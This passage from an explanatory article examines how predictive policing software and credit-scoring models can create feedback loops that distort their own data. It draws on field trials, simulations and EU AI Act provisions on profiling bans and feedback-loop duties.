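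Total arrests in the divisions barely changed, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, from 169 to 326. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm picking places with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. A forecast based on burglary reports would not pick up most of these extra arrests, but a department that fed arrests into the software would add them to the next forecast. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted in that case.

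The trial can show whether switching from an analyst's map to an algorithm's map changes who gets arrested that day. It can't show whether either map is fair, since the analysts may have had the same biases as the algorithm. It is also poorly suited to detecting a loop that builds up over years. The longest run was 239 days, and analyst days and algorithm days alternated within each division, so both maps relied on the same crime records. Any distortion that patrols added to those records would have affected both. To detect it, researchers would have to keep whole districts on different systems for years and compare the crime records with data the police don't produce, such as a survey of victims.

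In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) also compared software with ordinary hot-spot maps, but over a longer sequence of retraining. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore, assuming that each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there. In four of the eight scenarios, residents also reported 40% of crimes. Both PredPol's algorithm and the simpler maps produced feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm was the most accurate on average in seven scenarios and gave Black and white neighbourhoods the most equal shares of police in five.

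Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's bias grew faster, which could make it worse in the long run. That depends on the measure, because in five scenarios the racial gap in police shares grew fastest under one of the simpler maps. In some scenarios the drift was towards white neighbourhoods. The simulation uses Baltimore's police records as the true pattern of crime, so it can show how a new distortion grows but not how much distortion the records already contained. Its most useful finding is that dropping the software would not end the loop if analysts returned to drawing maps from the same records.

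### If patrols prevent crime

Defenders of predictive policing say that the urn model leaves out deterrence. If patrols deter burglaries, they reduce the number of new records instead of increasing it. The forecast of high crime is then self-defeating, and the next forecast should send the patrol elsewhere. In a Pittsburgh trial that Akpinar and colleagues describe, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so few that they could hardly drive a feedback loop. However, a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistically significant reduction in crime.

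At average patrol times, crime in Los Angeles fell by 7.4% when police used the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% when they used the analysts' maps. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews crime programmes, calls the algorithm's advantage statistically significant. Brantingham and colleagues say the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Two of them had a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion, which gives their caution some credibility.

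Jabri's study gives the clearest evidence of how patrols affect crime data. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added burglaries of homes and businesses to the crimes used to make its PredPol maps. The software kept producing maps the old way, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers had been told to patrol with boxes that the same formula picked after the change.

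Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, or nearly 30%, and did not move to neighbouring boxes. Shots-fired calls, which were also an input to the forecast, rose by more than 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 0.49. Residents may be more willing to call when police are nearby, and officers may hear shots themselves. The forecast was self-defeating for serious property and violent crime but self-fulfilling for shots-fired calls. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on which crimes a department enters into the software.

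Patrols that deter crime may still be unfair. Jabri found that arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in and around the boxes police were told to patrol, with no clear change for Black people. This doesn't contradict the Los Angeles result, because that trial compared two ways of choosing boxes, whereas Jabri estimated the effect of telling police to patrol a box at all. Jabri had no data on where officers actually went, so the estimates don't isolate the effect of their presence.

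### Use and regulation in 2025 and 2026

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, but place-based forecasting has continued elsewhere. In the United Kingdom, *Policing and AI*, a page by the research network SPRITE+, lists crime hot-spot prediction among the police pilots and applications already under way. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites West Midlands Police's knife-crime model as a deployed example. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the civil liberties group Liberty is campaigning for binding rules on the data police may feed into such systems and for independent testing before and after deployment.

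Some newer American systems select people instead of places. 404 Media found that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, according to a September 2026 account on Techdirt. The police then stop drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. These stops could also affect crime records, because officers can find contraband only in the cars they search.

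Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that rely solely on profiling a person or assessing their personality traits to assess or predict the risk that they will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover predictions about places, or systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts. It is aimed at tools like Chicago's "heat list", which Lum and Isaac describe as naming about 400 people whom the police expected to be involved in violence.

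Article 5 generally doesn't cover forecasts that rank streets or grid squares, because they don't assess individuals. The European Commission takes the same view in its 2025 guidelines, although a system that used a person's neighbourhood to score that person could fall under the ban. The ban therefore doesn't cover the type of forecast in the urn model and the Oakland, Los Angeles and Bogotá studies.

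## Lending: interest rates that cause default and refusals that leave no data

In policing, the main worry is that predictions distort the records. Lenders' predictions can also distort records when they lead to refusals, and they can cause defaults by raising interest rates. The 2020 credit simulation left out these defaults, so the evidence has to come from real loans.

### When the interest rate causes the default

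Card issuers rely heavily on credit scores when deciding whom to accept, and scores are among the main determinants of mortgage rates, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). Loan records usually show more defaults on loans with higher interest rates, which could have several explanations. The lender may have correctly identified risky borrowers and charged them more. Cautious borrowers may have turned down the expensive loans, leaving riskier borrowers to take them, which economists call adverse selection. Or the higher rates may have caused defaults by leaving people with more to pay, which is the only explanation of the three that makes the prediction self-fulfilling.

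*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lending market in which higher predicted risk draws in more borrowers from a riskier group but doesn't change whether any given borrower defaults. The simulation's formulas imply a default rate of 50% among ordinary borrowers and about 60% in the riskier group, which can make up as much as 80% of the pool. The overall default rate can therefore rise to about 58% without the interest rate causing any defaults, so the records can be misleading about whether higher rates cause default.

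To separate these explanations, Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, ran an experiment with a South African lender that typically charged 200% a year. In 2003 the lender wrote to about 58,000 former clients with good repayment records, and 4,348 of them took out loans. The researchers randomised three things:

- **The offer rate** was the monthly interest rate in the letter, which clients saw before deciding whether to apply.
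- **The contract rate** was the rate they actually paid. For 41% of clients it was lower than the offer, and they learned this only after the lender had approved them.
- **The future rate** applied to later loans. The lender promised 47% of clients that they would keep their contract rate for a year if they repaid on time.

If borrowers accept the same offer but pay different contract rates, any difference in default comes from the rate they pay, because the same offer attracted them all. Comparing default among borrowers who accepted different offers but pay the same rate reveals adverse selection.

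The promise of cheap future loans reduced default by 13% to 21%, depending on the measure. The contract rate mattered much less. Only one of eight estimates of its effect was even marginally significant, and it implied that cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point would reduce the time borrowers spent in arrears by about 3%. The estimates for adverse selection all had the expected sign, but none was significant.

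This is weak evidence that a high rate on the current loan causes default, and better evidence that people repay when they have something to lose. A borrower who expects to keep paying high rates may have nothing to lose by defaulting. But all the clients had repaid earlier loans, and most of the new loans lasted only four months, so interest had little time to build up.

*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and longer trial that found a clearer effect. A Mexican bank randomly assigned 144,000 existing cardholders interest rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45%. Because the cardholders already had the card, the rate couldn't affect who signed up. Over 26 months, 19% of the comparison group, who paid 45%, defaulted. Cutting the rate to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points. Cardholders on lower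 rates bought more but still owed less, because less interest accumulated on their old debts.

The interest-rate cut had no detectable effect on the newest customers, who defaulted about twice as often as the most established ones. Mexican regulators had expected the cut to reduce default by 8.6 percentage points over 18 months, but it reduced default by about 1 point. Losing a formal job raised default by 7.6 points over the same period, seven times the effect of the cut.

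The Mexican result gives a rough idea of how strong the feedback loop could be. Suppose a card issuer adds two points of interest for every extra point of predicted default. If raising interest by 30 points raises default by 2.5 points, each extra point of predicted default causes about 0.17 points of actual default. Two groups whose default rates would differ by 10 points at equal interest rates would end up 12 points apart after repeated retraining, so the loop would cause about a sixth of the final gap.

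That conclusion may not hold in other markets. Castellanos and colleagues cite two studies in which default responded about ten times as strongly to interest rates, in proportional terms. With feedback that strong, the same pricing rule would widen the gap each time the model was retrained, until the lender stopped lending to the riskier group.

Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, measured how credit scores themselves affect default. When people apply for credit, lenders check their records, and these inquiries can lower their scores. A scoring rule counts several inquiries within 14 days as one, so people whose inquiries fall just outside that window get lower scores than people with nearly identical records whose inquiries fall just inside it. One extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. Default did not change among people with clean records,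 but it rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with past credit problems. For them, at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default was self-fulfilling. This estimate covers every way a lower score can hurt someone, including refusals, lower credit limits and higher rates.

Duarte and Fonseca show that a scoring company would want to limit these defaults if it aimed for accurate forecasts, but not if it aimed to separate defaulters from non-defaulters. If a lower score raises someone's risk of default from 20% to 23.2%, the outcome becomes harder to forecast, and the expected squared error of even a perfectly calibrated prediction rises from 0.160 to 0.178. But the extra defaults occur among low scorers, so they make the score seem better at identifying defaulters. In the hospital example, by contrast, minimising performative risk favoured the harmful model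 because that model made death certain.

A legal cap on interest rates limits how much a lender can charge for risk, but the lender may then refuse the loan. Caps are more likely to affect riskier borrowers, according to a study of 36% caps in three US states on the New York Fed's research blog (Liberty Street Economics, 2026).

### Refusals that leave no data

A lender observes repayment only for applicants it approves. Repayment is therefore an example of selective labels, which are outcomes observed only for people who received a certain decision.

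Suppose a lender refuses any group whose estimated default rate is above 15%. One group has a true rate of 10%, but by chance 4 of its first 20 loans default. The lender estimates a rate of 20% and stops lending to the group. It then gets no more repayment data from the group, so retraining its model leaves the estimate at 20%.

Unlike an overly pessimistic estimate, an overly optimistic one tends to get corrected, because the lender keeps making loans and seeing how many default. If another group has a true default rate of 20% but only 2 of its first 20 loans default, the lender estimates 10% and keeps lending. After another 200 loans, about 40 of which default, the estimate rises to 19% and the lender stops lending to the group.

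This error is more likely in small groups. If the true default rate is 10%, the chance that more than 15% of loans default is 13% in a group of 20 loans and 4% in a group of 100.

Lenders share repayment records through credit bureaus, so one lender's mistake need not be permanent if others continue to lend. The mistake is harder to correct when many lenders rely on the same score.

Lenders also estimate the risk of refused applicants from the records of approved ones, which can go badly wrong. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) simulated a new bank that knows applicants' credit scores but not how likely people with each score are to repay. The bank starts cautiously, lending only to applicants above a chosen score, then fits a model to their repayments and uses it to decide on everyone. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher,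 on a scale from 300 to 820, the resulting decisions were close to useless, however much data the bank collected. The researchers also proved that a bank that starts out too strict will never reach the best rule if each update approves only people the previous rule could have approved.

### Thin files and noisy scores

Some groups also have less informative credit records before a lender makes any decision. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied the credit reports of 50 million Americans and found that a widely used score predicted default less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, with an AUC 7% to 9% lower than for other applicants. Training a separate model for each group hardly helped, because much of the problem lay in the records. Many of these applicants had thin files, meaning few past loans or a short credit history. Differences in the records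 explained about half of the gap in predictive power.

Noise in credit scores can lead to refusals even when the scores aren't biased against anyone on average. The less reliable an applicant's score is, the more weight a lender should give to the average risk of similar applicants. Suppose two groups each have an average risk of 20%, the cut-off is 15%, and an applicant from each group has a score indicating a 10% risk. If the lender gives the non-minority applicant's score a weight of 80%, its estimate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%, and it approves the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times that for other applicants. In this example, that would reduce the weight of the minority applicant's score to about 45% and raise the estimate to 15.5%, so the lender would refuse. Where the average applicant is safe enough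 to qualify, noise has the opposite effect and helps some risky applicants get loans.

In one model of the US mortgage market, making credit scores equally precise for all groups would reduce the gap in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people who were already worth lending to.

A refused applicant can't build up a repayment record with the loan, so their credit file stays thin. Blattner and Nelson call this persistence "credit score hysteresis" and propose it as a consequence of their findings, but they don't measure how much of today's gap earlier refusals caused. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) found that by age 25, Black Americans and people from low-income families already had significantly lower credit scores than others, made more credit applications and relied more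 on expensive alternative loans.

### When more approvals leave a group worse off

It may seem that lenders should simply approve more applicants from groups with low approval rates. But a loan helps someone's credit record only if the borrower repays it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model of this effect. If ρ is an approved applicant's chance of repaying, the expected change in their score is

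Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the loss from defaulting. Refused applicants' scores do not change.

Suppose repayment adds 50 points and default takes away 100. A loan then raises someone's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. Suppose also that the bank earns 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so it needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even. Group A has 100 applicants:

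| Applicants | Chance of repaying | Expected score change | Bank's expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +35 | +0.5 |
| 20 | 70% | +5 | −0.5 |
| 60 | 50% | −25 | −1.5 |

A bank that cares only about profit lends to the safest 20, which raises the whole group's average score by 7 points. Now suppose a regulator requires equal approval rates, and 80% of applicants in group B have a 90% chance of repaying. If group A makes up less than a quarter of all applicants, the bank profits most by approving 80% of each group. In group A it now lends to 40 people who have only a 50% chance of repaying, and the group's average score falls by 2 points.

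Liu and colleagues prove that profit-seeking lending cannot lower a group's average score if every loan that is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. Requiring equal approval rates across groups can lower it, and so can requiring equal approval rates among people who would repay. In some cases, the second rule leads the bank to approve fewer applicants from the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

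They suggest choosing loans to raise the group's average score as much as possible while limiting the bank's loss of profit. In the example, the bank would lend to the 40 safest applicants, for an average gain of 8 points. The additional 20 loans would cost it 10 units of expected profit. The method requires knowing how likely people are to repay and how their scores will respond.

In the model, the bank knows these probabilities, but a bank with selective labels may not. Liu and colleagues show that if the bank underestimates a disadvantaged group's scores, fairness rules are harmful in fewer situations. A required approval rate could greatly help the group that the lender excluded after 4 early defaults, because it would restart lending and produce the data needed to correct the estimate.

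### Lending to find out who repays

A lender can also correct the mistake by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If their true default rate is 10%, the lender could estimate it from 200 such loans with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is usually enough to show that the rate is below the 15% cut-off.

The cost depends on the true default rate. Suppose each loan is for $5,000, and the lender breaks even at a 15% default rate and loses the whole loan on each default. The 200 loans would earn about $59,000 if the true rate is 10%, and lose about $59,000 if it is 20%. The lender would bear that loss, but the 40 borrowers who defaulted would also damage their credit records. Much of the benefit would go to later applicants. A lender that wanted reliable estimates for many kinds of applicant would need a separate sample for each.

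Kilbertus and colleagues propose building this exploration into the decision rule by giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval. The lender can still approve everyone it expects to repay, and give the rest a chance that falls as their predicted risk rises. It then corrects for the unequal chances by weighting the results in the same way as the reweighted patrol records, so a borrower who had a 5% chance of approval counts as 20 people. This removes the bias but makes the estimates noisy, because a single default by that borrower counts as 20 defaults. Applicants with the same record would also get different decisions by luck.

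Exploration addresses selective labels but not the effect of interest rates. If the lender charges its trial borrowers a high rate, the extra interest may cause some of their defaults. The lender would then overestimate these borrowers' risk on ordinary terms.

### Estimating repayments that nobody saw

Lenders can try to infer whether refused applicants would have repaid. To do this, Blattner and Nelson looked at whether people who were refused a mortgage repaid their other debts, such as car loans. They also used a pattern in US lending: banks lend more freely just before regulators examine how well the banks serve their local communities. The loans made only because an examination is near show how applicants close to the cut-off repay.

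This costs much less than making new loans, and no applicant takes on a debt they may not be able to repay. But anyone the method misjudges remains excluded. It also works least well where the problem is greatest, because people with the least credit history may have no other loans to examine, and loans made when a bank lent more freely reveal little about applicants far below its cut-off. Like exploration, the method addresses only selective labels.

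### Separating the borrower's risk from the price

To account for defaults that high rates cause, a lender must predict each borrower's chance of default at each possible rate. A lender can estimate this reliably by randomising rates, but not from ordinary records. DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis (2021), in *Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, used an online lender's experiment to estimate how interest rates affect both demand for loans and the cost of providing them.

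The Mexican and South African experiments set rates at or below what customers would normally have paid, so the lender lost interest income. An experiment that raised rates would cost borrowers money instead. Neither kind of experiment would show how applicants who are normally refused would repay, unless the lender also approved some of them.

In Mexico, an interest rate 30 percentage points higher caused 2.5 more defaults per 100 cardholders over 26 months, but it also brought in up to 30 extra pesos a year on every 100 pesos of debt. A lender interested only in profit would probably charge the higher rate even if it knew the rate caused defaults. To prevent these defaults, the lender would have to give weight to the harm to borrowers, or a regulator would have to cap the rate.

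### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must develop them to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include assessing people's creditworthiness and setting their credit scores, except when the system is used to detect financial fraud.

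These duties don't apply yet. A July 2026 amendment moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The amendment also clarified the scope of a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The grace period generally exempts systems already in use before the starting date unless their design later changes significantly.

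Article 15 doesn't specify which measures a lender should take, so random approvals and statistical estimates could both qualify. It also leaves unclear whether a model refitted once a year "continues to learn". A model that is never retrained falls outside this duty, even if the bank keeps using it to refuse a creditworthy group or to set rates that cause defaults.
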